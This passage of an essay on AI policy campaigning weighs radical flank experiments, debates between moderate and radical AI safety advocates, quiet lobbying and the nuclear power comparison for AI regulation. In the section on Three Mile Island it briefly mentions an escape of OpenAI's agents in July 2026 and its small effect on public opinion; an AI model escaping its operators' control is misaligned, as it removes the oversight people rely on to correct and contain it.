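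The second experiment followed the same steps with 1,656 people and used two climate groups. Depending on the version, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in homes and cars over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

| What people read about the first group | Support for the moderate animal rights group (out of 7) | Support for the moderate climate group (out of 100) |
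|---|---|---|
| Moderate demands, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate demands, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demands, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical demands, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Averaged over both kinds of demand, radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second. Both increases are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more about 54% of the time. People seemed to find the moderate group less radical by contrast and to identify with it more. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

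In the animal rights experiment, drastic tactics lowered support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times what the moderates gained. Neither experiment detected a change in support for the wider cause, such as eating less meat or backing climate policies. A moderate organisation might welcome the extra approval, but someone who wants a law on AI would care more about whether the law became more popular.

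Radical demands had no detectable effect on support for the moderates. Most AI campaigners combine radical demands with peaceful tactics, as in the third row of the table. In both experiments, support was slightly higher in that row than in the first, though either difference could be due to chance. A peaceful call for a ban might therefore help the moderates a little, and there is no sign that it hurts them.

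Other studies have had mixed results. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, found that a radical wing increased support for moderates in a British experiment with 485 people. In an American experiment with 455 people, its only effect was to reduce support for the radicals. Surveys of 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway in November 2022 suggested that growing awareness of the protesters increased support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments in which extreme protests made people identify less with the cause itself.

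Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments may also exaggerate the benefit. Their participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which sharpens the contrast. In politics, opponents can try to persuade the public that the two groups are one, which might shrink the effect or make it negative. This is a danger for Amodei, since AFP has already put him in the same camp as Yudkowsky.

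Moderates can reduce the danger by keeping their distance. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist who was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Both Stop AI and the campaign group PauseAI condemned violence, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*.

The public may not regard a pause as radical. Haines's *Radical Flank Effects* defines radicalism by how legitimate outside audiences find a group's aims, language and tactics. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, most American adults supported an immediate pause. A demand that people already accept can't do much to make a milder one look reasonable to them, though calls for a pause might still have that effect on members of Congress.

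Nobody seems to have run a radical flank experiment on AI campaigns. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) describes the nearest recent study, a trial of messages by the research group Social Change Lab. In March 2026, the group had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction came last with 14. This suggests that the campaigners' main warning is a poor way to recruit the public, as Trippenbach and colleagues had argued. The trial doesn't show whether hearing that warning changes what people think of a moderate group.

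### The threat of something stricter

Radicals can also help moderates by frightening the people who would otherwise block any compromise, even if public opinion of the moderates doesn't change. California's legislators passed their milder nuclear law in 1976 just before the vote on Proposition 15. In 2018 they passed a data privacy law within a week to keep a stricter version off the ballot. In both cases the radical demand led legislators to compromise. The experiments could not have detected this effect because they measured only public support.

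Suppose a mild AI law would cost a company 2 units and a strict one would cost it 10. If the company thinks the strict law has a 30% chance of passing, it can expect fighting every proposal to cost 3, so it should accept the mild law if doing so ends the campaign for the strict one.

If the campaigners keep campaigning anyway and the chance of the strict law falls only to 20%, accepting the mild law has an expected cost of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10, or 3.6. The company now does better by fighting. Uncompromising allies are therefore most useful to moderates when they are strong enough to threaten companies but likely to lose support once a compromise passes. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, which probably did not worry any company much. The local campaigns against data centres are far stronger, but an AI safety law would not satisfy them.

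### Who thinks more clearly?

People who worry about AI also disagree about what campaigning does to a person's judgement. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Shlegeris (2025), who works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies safety measures for AI, argued that working as a moderate is better for it. He used "moderate" narrowly, to mean someone who looks for cheap precautions that AI companies might adopt and tries to get the companies to spend a little more on safety. His radicals are those who campaign for costly restrictions, such as PauseAI and MIRI. A congressional aide who drafts a law on audits doesn't fit easily into either group.

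The moderates Shlegeris describes spend their time with company staff who know the subject and will notice if they bluff. They learn from people who disagree, and they can put caveats in their arguments and check whether anybody does what they asked. Radicals mostly address people who know little about AI and whose attention they first have to win. Shlegeris thought this made many of them sloppy and too fond of slogans. He also granted that moderates can become too friendly with the companies, and that they can think clearly about details and still have the wrong overall strategy.

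Yudkowsky replied that people who want to be moderates are selected for believing "nice-sounding moderate things". His examples were reports from the circle around Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. One put the median date for AGI at 2050, and another, by Joseph Carlsmith, put the risk of catastrophe at 5%. He thought the main appeal of both numbers was that they sounded reasonable at the time. He also criticised a researcher who puts the chance of doom at 99.9999%, and did not claim that extreme views are safer.

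Selection of this kind can shift a group's average view without anyone being dishonest or changing their mind. Suppose five analysts put the risk at 5% and five put it at 60%, for an average of 32.5%. If four of the gloomier ones feel out of place and leave, the average among the rest is about 14%. If four of the more hopeful ones leave a campaign group that starts with the same mixture, its average rises to about 51%.

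Yudkowsky wrongly wrote that Carlsmith gave only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build AI that acts on its own. Carlsmith's figure was for *strong incentives* to build a more narrowly defined type of system, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. Another commenter pointed out that a person can pursue a moderate strategy without holding moderate beliefs. Someone who expects disaster may still try to persuade a company to adopt one more safeguard. Shlegeris was defending the strategy, so two bad forecasts don't refute his argument.

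Others questioned whether company staff were the right audience, however well informed. A PauseAI volunteer said that campaigners also make specific requests, and described a campaign over testing commitments that Google DeepMind had allegedly broken. The volunteer also thought that a radical flank prepares people to listen to moderates. This is the only claim in the exchange that the experiments address, and they provide weak support for it when the tactics are drastic, which PauseAI's are not.

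No one has tested whether either role damages a person's judgement. Yudkowsky picked his examples after events had gone against them, and Shlegeris relied on his impressions of people he knows. A fair test would score every dated forecast from both groups.

### Tegmark's two camps

People often asked Max Tegmark whether he was a "boomer" or a "doomer", which reduced the whole subject to a single scale. In October 2025, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) proposed two camps instead. Camp A wants to race to superintelligence safely because it thinks someone will build it anyway, while Camp B does not want to race.

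In 2023, members of both camps signed a short statement on the risk of extinction. A 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence divided the two camps. Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign it, but none did.

Several readers objected that the question itself would polarise people. One wanted to work for global coordination, prepare for a race in case that failed, and let a fairly responsible developer continue in the meantime, a combination that fits neither camp. Camp B also groups people who never want superintelligence with people who want it once it is safe. A commenter who appears to work at OpenAI refused to sign for more practical reasons, arguing that nobody agrees on what superintelligence means and that a ban could lead developers to work in secret. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* called Tegmark's framing counterproductive and offered another.

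Tegmark's defenders thought the old unity had been false. They argued that if one group's plan would kill everybody, being polite about its "nuanced view" only hides the danger. They have a point, because an alliance that can't say whether to build the technology it fears will struggle to propose a law. But people quickly used the camps to pass judgement. Someone who reposted *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do the most good they can, concluded that most of the effective altruism movement was in Camp A and on the wrong side of history.

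The camps have also become a poor guide to policy. Tegmark wrote that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to want binding safety standards. Amodei did not sign the 2025 statement, but a year later he asked for compulsory tests and a legal speed limit. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the letter on pacing, so anyone who had assumed they all belonged to Camp A would have missed possible allies.

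In the radical flank experiments, moderates benefited because people could tell them apart from the radicals. A label that covers both a licensing system and a permanent ban makes that harder, which suggests it may also hurt moderates, though nobody has tested this on AI.

### Did the warnings speed AI up?

*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) argues that two decades of campaigners' warnings backfired, because telling people that superintelligence was possible and immensely powerful inspired some of them to build it. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference, and months later they helped found OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

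Landau-Taylor expected campaigners to make the same mistake with governments. He thought that if they convinced the US government that AI is the key to the future, it would take over the research for military purposes instead of stopping it. He also saw no reason why a delay should help, since he thought American institutions were getting worse.

His history is the strongest part of the argument, but it doesn't show how much sooner AI arrived as a result. Other companies had their own reasons to build it. Much of the help he describes came from people who funded, advised or joined the companies, which is closer to Shlegeris's moderate strategy than to protesting outside an office. The history therefore counts against insiders at least as much as against campaigners.

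Critics answered that a delay is mainly meant to give technical research more time. Safety research accumulates even while governments decline, so a delay can help as long as that research is making progress. The military takeover had not happened by late 2026. California and New York had passed safety laws since Landau-Taylor wrote, which counts a little against his claim that campaigning for regulation is bound to fail. Radical flank studies can't settle any of this, because they measure how people feel about a moderate group, not whether a warning attracts investors.

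### The case for working quietly

If loud campaigns are risky, moderates might do better to avoid attention. "Secret congress" is a nickname for the bipartisan work American legislators manage to do when few people are watching. Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* (2026) that rules for the most advanced AI should be made this way, because they need to be precise and a slightly wrong version could be worse than none.

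He expects that once the public cares strongly about an issue, the outcome will depend more on prices, jobs and the general mood than on the merits of a rule. Politicians will attach AI to whatever they were already campaigning about. Public anger is effective at blocking proposals, such as the freezes on state AI laws, because people can oppose a bill for many different reasons, but the coalition splits when it has to agree on an alternative.

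Leicht concedes that quiet work can't deliver everything, and that large payments to people who lose their jobs, for example, would need public pressure. Postponing the public's say also troubles him, but he thinks elected representatives deserve a chance to produce something for voters to judge. He would still use a politer form of the threat in the earlier calculation, citing the prospect of an angry public to get companies to negotiate.

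The main weakness of working quietly is that it leaves the public argument to others, and the companies are good at quiet work too. Hillier's *You (Probably) Don't Know How Pressure Politics Work* reports that 81% of American advocates who lobbied to keep things as they were had some success, compared with 41% of those who lobbied for change. Lobbying works best on small, uncontroversial matters that the public ignores, and AI is no longer one of them. *In DC a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quotes a report that a campaign led by IBM and Meta had already made some worried lawmakers tone down their warnings.

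Persuading a politician in private may also not be enough. PauseAI says that a member of the European Parliament agreed with its case but could not act without public support. This is weak evidence, because PauseAI was arguing for its own usefulness, but the politician's problem is common. But ControlAI, with a team of three, persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back safety measures publicly. It used the same warning about extinction that came last in the British trial, so a message that fails with the public can evidently persuade legislators who have time to hear the argument.

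The fight over the bipartisan draft of June 2026 shows how hard it is to judge these strategies from outside. Safety groups rejected the draft because it would have overridden state laws. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Lori Trahan, the draft's Democratic sponsor. Leicht complains in *The Flood* that the advertisements ignored the draft's safety measures and linked the override to murders and school shootings. He thinks the groups held out because they expected a better offer later.

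They got one within weeks, in the FRONTIER Act. The pressure may have produced the better terms, or the sponsors may have offered them anyway to win over Democrats. If the bill lapses in January, the compromise will not become law, even if the groups helped to improve it.

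## How far does the nuclear comparison carry over to AI?

Marc Andreessen and the campaigners he opposes both use nuclear technology as a warning. He thinks society was too afraid of it, while they think governments should control AI as strictly as they control reactors or bombs.

### Rival lessons from the same history

Early users of the comparison mostly wanted more caution. In July 2015 Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, compared unlimited intelligence with the unlimited energy nuclear scientists had once hoped for. He said both seem wonderful until one thinks of the risks. He also noticed a difference: nuclear weapons rules deal with objects and materials, whereas AI would be "a bewildering variety of software" (quoted in *'Artificial Intelligence is as dangerous as NUCLEAR WEAPONS'*, 2015).

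In 2021 Joanna Bryson, who studies the ethics of technology, argued that useful AI does not make up for harmful AI, just as clean electricity from reactors does not remove the need to prevent nuclear war. But her argument, like Russell's in 2015, mixes power stations with bombs. Few people think governments have been too strict about bombs, so the nuclear comparison can support either lesson, depending on whether a writer has power stations or bombs in mind. Russell has since turned to the civilian comparison, and in June 2026, according to AInauten, he asked for licences and minimum safety standards for the most advanced AI, comparable to those for nuclear power, aircraft or buildings.

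Scott Aaronson drew the lesson about too much caution in *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, eight months before Andreessen's manifesto. Aaronson, a computer scientist who called himself a moderate, was then working on safety at OpenAI. He recalled that anti-nuclear activists had felt certain they were saving the world, and wrote that they had forced it to burn more fossil fuel by making nuclear power expensive. He said he had never read of an activist with "a smidgen of doubt", although the Union of Concerned Scientists had started with a question that tests could answer. He also blamed activists for high costs more than the evidence supports. One reader added that many people in the 1970s expected oil to run out soon, so they could hardly have foreseen decades of cheap fossil fuel.

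Aaronson concluded that people should distrust confident predictions about AI, including utopian ones. Andreessen went much further, claiming in his manifesto that people invented the precautionary principle to stop nuclear power and calling this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". Legal scholars usually trace the principle to West German environmental policy of the early 1970s, which was largely about air pollution. According to AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects claims about AI, the manifesto also says that slowing AI will cost lives and that letting people die this way is a form of murder.

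AI Impacts agrees with Andreessen that refusing nuclear power was costly, but uses the history to show that a society can refuse a valuable technology. This supports the case for a pause on AI, because critics of a pause often say that nobody can stop AI.

The comparison depends on how valuable nuclear power was. AI Impacts imagined moving a fifth of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear power. If better rules made nuclear power $20 cheaper per megawatt-hour, the country would save $16 billion a year and avoid some 20,000 deaths from air pollution. But this assumes that Americans could build reactors as cheaply as South Koreans do, at about a quarter of the American cost. Compared with natural gas, nuclear power would save almost no money. The United States therefore had a fairly weak commercial incentive to expand nuclear power, and companies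 expect far more from AI.

Germany is a better example because it closed plants that already worked. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of them cost billions of dollars and caused 1,100 deaths a year, while saving only $0.2 billion in waste and accident risk.

Nuclear power offers a moderate lesson that few people draw. Roots of Progress, a pro-technology newsletter, argues that much nuclear safety work was very good, including the containment buildings around reactors. It rejects the choice between obsessing over safety and opposing safety measures.

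### Would an accident turn the public against AI?

People who work on AI policy have also studied Three Mile Island to predict how the public might react to a "warning shot", an AI accident that does visible harm but stops short of catastrophe. Nobody died in the accident itself, yet it attracted more attention than earlier, deadlier nuclear accidents in the United States. The circumstances seem to have mattered more than the damage. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to cover it up, had opened less than two weeks before. In the first week after the accident, television networks gave it 40% of their evening news, and the plant's operator had to retract its early reassurances. If AI follows this pattern, the public's reaction will depend heavily on the stories people already know and on whether they trust the company responsible.

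The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a small test of whether an AI incident would shift public opinion. The share of Americans who thought AI was advancing too quickly was almost the same in September as in February. Pew and AP-NORC worded their questions differently, which could hide a modest change, but nothing suggests a shift like the one in 1979, when supporters of new nuclear plants lost nearly all of their lead over opponents. AI executives reacted far more than the public did. Similarly, the nuclear industry tightened its own practices after Three Mile Island, arguably with more success than the regulator had.

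The escape hurt nobody, but a deadly accident might have a much larger effect. Russell told NDTV that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would push world leaders to act on AI safety. Tangermann, in *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, cites a report in The Economist that company heads fear such a disaster because it could turn the public against AI. Russell and the company heads could both be right, because an angry public can demand useful safety rules along with excessive ones.

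### Feature by feature

A difference between AI and reactors can affect overshoot by changing how strict governments become or how much strictness the danger warrants.

| Feature | Reactors | AI | Overshoot for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | A regional disaster | Human extinction, if the warnings are right | Less likely if they are right, likelier if they are wrong |
| Who bears the risk | Mostly people nearby | Everyone | Less likely |
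| Substitutes | Coal, gas, wind and solar power | Few for AI that people already use | Less likely for current products, likelier for future systems |
| Capital and building time | Billions of dollars and about a decade | Billions of dollars, but models take months | Less likely |
| Number of users | A few power companies buy reactors | Huge numbers of people use AI directly | Less likely |
| Ease of copying | Builders must construct each one | Anyone with the files can copy a model | Less likely |
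| Rivalry between states | Weak for civilian reactors | Strong | Less likely |
| Speed of change | Decades | Months | Both overshoot and too little caution are likelier |
| Revising the rules | Closed plants are hard to reopen | Developers can restart quickly | Less likely to last |

Most rows suggest that anyone who reasons from nuclear power will overestimate the risk of overshoot for AI, but the first row could outweigh all the others.

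Russell put numbers on the *worst case* in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). He said that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, they should accept at most a one in 100 million chance of extinction, and perhaps only one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies an extinction risk of about one in 1,000 a year. Some company heads have given much higher figures for catastrophe, though not per year. Google's Sundar Pichai put the chance at 10% and Amodei put it at 25%. If the danger is anywhere near this large, even very strict limits would not go too far.

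Russell's standard is stricter than the one countries have applied to reactors. Makarin and colleagues estimate that serious core damage occurs in older American plants once in 20,000 years of operation, 500 times the meltdown rate Russell treated as acceptable. Reactor engineers also have decades of operating records, but no such records exist for superintelligence, so no developer could show that its system met a one-in-a-billion limit, and a law requiring such proof would in effect be a ban.

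The people at risk from a reactor mostly live near it, which gives them a reason to organise and a local government to organise through. Extinction from AI would threaten everyone equally, so no town has a special reason to lead the opposition. Job losses, however, could fall heavily on one profession, whose members might fight AI as hard as residents fought nearby reactors.

*Substitutes* made nuclear power easy to give up, because a lamp works equally well on electricity from coal. The economist John Quiggin (2023) told Andreessen that solar power was the better example of technological success. The world was adding about 400 gigawatts of it a year, nearly as much as all its nuclear capacity. Comparing capacity overstates solar power's contribution. If panels average 15% of their full output and reactors 90%, a year's new panels produce only a sixth as much electricity as all the reactors.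 At that rate, the panels would still catch up in about six years.

People who use a chatbot every day would notice if it disappeared, and Aaronson put the number of ChatGPT sign-ups at 100 million within three months of its release. Kuran and Sunstein observed that people rarely give up things whose benefits they can plainly see. Superintelligence, however, has no users to defend it, and today's AI may look like a perfectly good substitute to most voters. Overshoot therefore seems more likely for the most advanced future systems than for everyday products, the reverse of the mixture Mowshowitz feared.

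Long building times made reactors vulnerable to new rules. AI Impacts notes that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and it considers rule changes during construction especially damaging. If regulators change the rules every three years, a reactor that takes 12 years to build will face four changes, while a six-month training run has a one in six chance of facing any. Data centres fall in between, since they also need a lot of money before they earn anything.

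*Rivalry* probably makes the largest difference. In Fortune (2026), Russell says that the head of every major AI company wants to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would take the lead and investors would remove anyone who tried. Governments have similar fears about one another. A government may also press ahead with a technology that it believes is vital to the nation, as France did with nuclear power. After the 1973 oil crisis, it announced an enormous reactor programme without public or parliamentary debate. Protesters failed to stop the programme, and nuclear power came to supply about 70% of the country's electricity. An international agreement on AI could remove the rivalry, but it would also create the strictly enforced worldwide halt that Bostrom considered hardest to end.

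Easy copying makes a complete halt even harder, since no government can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But the contrast Russell drew in 2015 is weaker now, because developers train the largest models on specialised chips in enormous data centres, and inspectors can count these as they count nuclear equipment. A ban would therefore be much easier to enforce on future models than on existing ones.

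AI changes so fast that a proportionate rule can become disproportionate within a year. A limit designed for this year's models may catch harmless ones next year and miss dangerous ones that work differently. But developers can resume work quickly once a revised rule allows it. According to Russell, as summarised by AInauten, the White House restricted foreigners' access to some of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and the company shut those models down entirely. A company can switch such a service back on far more easily than an owner can revive a reactor whose staff and suppliers have left. However, the company still needs permission, and legislators may be no quicker to repeal a bad AI law than California has been to repeal its nuclear one.

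Even nuclear rules can loosen, and AI is now part of the reason. Nuclear development often takes ten to twenty years, according to AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*, and AI companies want electricity much sooner. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, accuse the American government of undermining nuclear safety rules to help these companies. Martin, in *Nuclear-Powered AI*, warns that officials are relaxing AI rules, nuclear rules and environmental reviews together. If these critics are right, nuclear power could stop being the standard example of too much caution and become an example of too little. Andreessen discussed the growing support for nuclear power in a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), five months after his manifesto.

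### Data centres are the closest parallel

Data centres, like reactors, are large, expensive sites that disturb their neighbours and mostly serve customers who live elsewhere. Voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot on them in November 2026, and lenders have had trouble insuring some of the biggest projects.

A letter from the AI newsletter The Batch (2026), reposted by traeai, directly compares AI with nuclear power. It argues that oil companies spent years creating fear of nuclear energy, and that data centres now have a far worse environmental reputation than they deserve. Fossil-fuel companies did exploit the alarm after Chernobyl, but people who complain about their electricity bills know what they pay from the bills themselves, not from a rival industry.

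Local opposition need not last. About fifteen years ago, American energy companies faced protests over fracking, which extracts oil and gas by breaking up rock underground. The companies ran campaigns about cheaper gas and well-paid jobs, and the industry then expanded enormously.

Blocking a site also has different effects for nuclear power and AI. Blocking a reactor prevents it from producing electricity. If a town blocks a data centre, the company can train the same model somewhere else and sell it to the town's residents over the internet. The town avoids the data centre's noise but is still exposed to the AI and any danger that comes with it.

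If many towns refuse data centres, computing power may grow more slowly, but developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Suppose computing power doubles every year and better methods triple what each chip can do, so combined capacity grows sixfold a year. If local opposition cuts the growth in computing power to 50% a year, combined capacity still grows four and a half times a year. Developers would then need about 2.4 years to make the progress they would otherwise have made in two.

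Local fights over data centres could matter more as the start of a national movement. AI Impacts points out that Germany's anti-nuclear movement began with opposition to a single plant, at Wyhl, and grew into organisations that included the Green Party, which later helped to pass the country's first nuclear phase-out law. But the people at Wyhl already objected to nuclear power stations, while many opponents of data centres object to water use and electricity prices. Campaigners against AI would have to persuade these opponents to care about what the computers do.

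### Can one technology establish a pattern?

The most serious objection to these comparisons is that nuclear power is only one technology, and writers choose it because its history suits their argument. Cars and X-rays also frightened people, but hardly anyone cites them as examples of overshoot.

One example is little evidence of how common overshoot is, even if it is chosen at random. Suppose someone thinks the share of risky technologies that suffer overshoot is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. They then pick one technology at random and find that it suffered overshoot. Their probability that the true share is below *s* is now *s*², so their 95% range runs from about 16% to 99%. Nuclear power was not picked at random, so it is weaker evidence than this.

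AI Impacts and Andreessen make different claims, which need different amounts of evidence. AI Impacts needs only one clear example to refute the idea that people always build a valuable technology, and Germany probably provides it. Andreessen needs several, because he is warning about what precaution usually does. The Daily Beast offered biotechnology as a second case, blaming exaggerated fears for malnutrition that killed millions. Others look for cases of restraint that people tend to approve of. The podcast Clearer Thinking groups nuclear power with chemical weapons and germline engineering (changing human DNA in ways that children inherit).

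Governments in France, Germany, Italy and the United States had the same nuclear technology and knew of the same accidents, but they made very different choices. The French and German publics held similar views of nuclear power during the main disputes. In Germany, opponents gained a political party and eventually a place in government, while French opponents had no comparable ally and faced a state that had already decided to build. This suggests that public fear leads to overshoot mainly where opponents can block projects or enter government.

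The nuclear comparison suggests that opponents' routes to influencing policy are a more useful thing to examine in the case of AI than public panic. American opponents of AI can use state legislatures, courts and local ballots, and politicians in both parties now compete for worried voters. But the nuclear evidence comes from a few countries that watched one another and bought fuel in the same markets, so their outcomes were not independent. Europe's experience with GM crops resembles Germany's with nuclear power more than France's, and the history of recombinant DNA resembles neither, so these cases give no reliable odds for AI.
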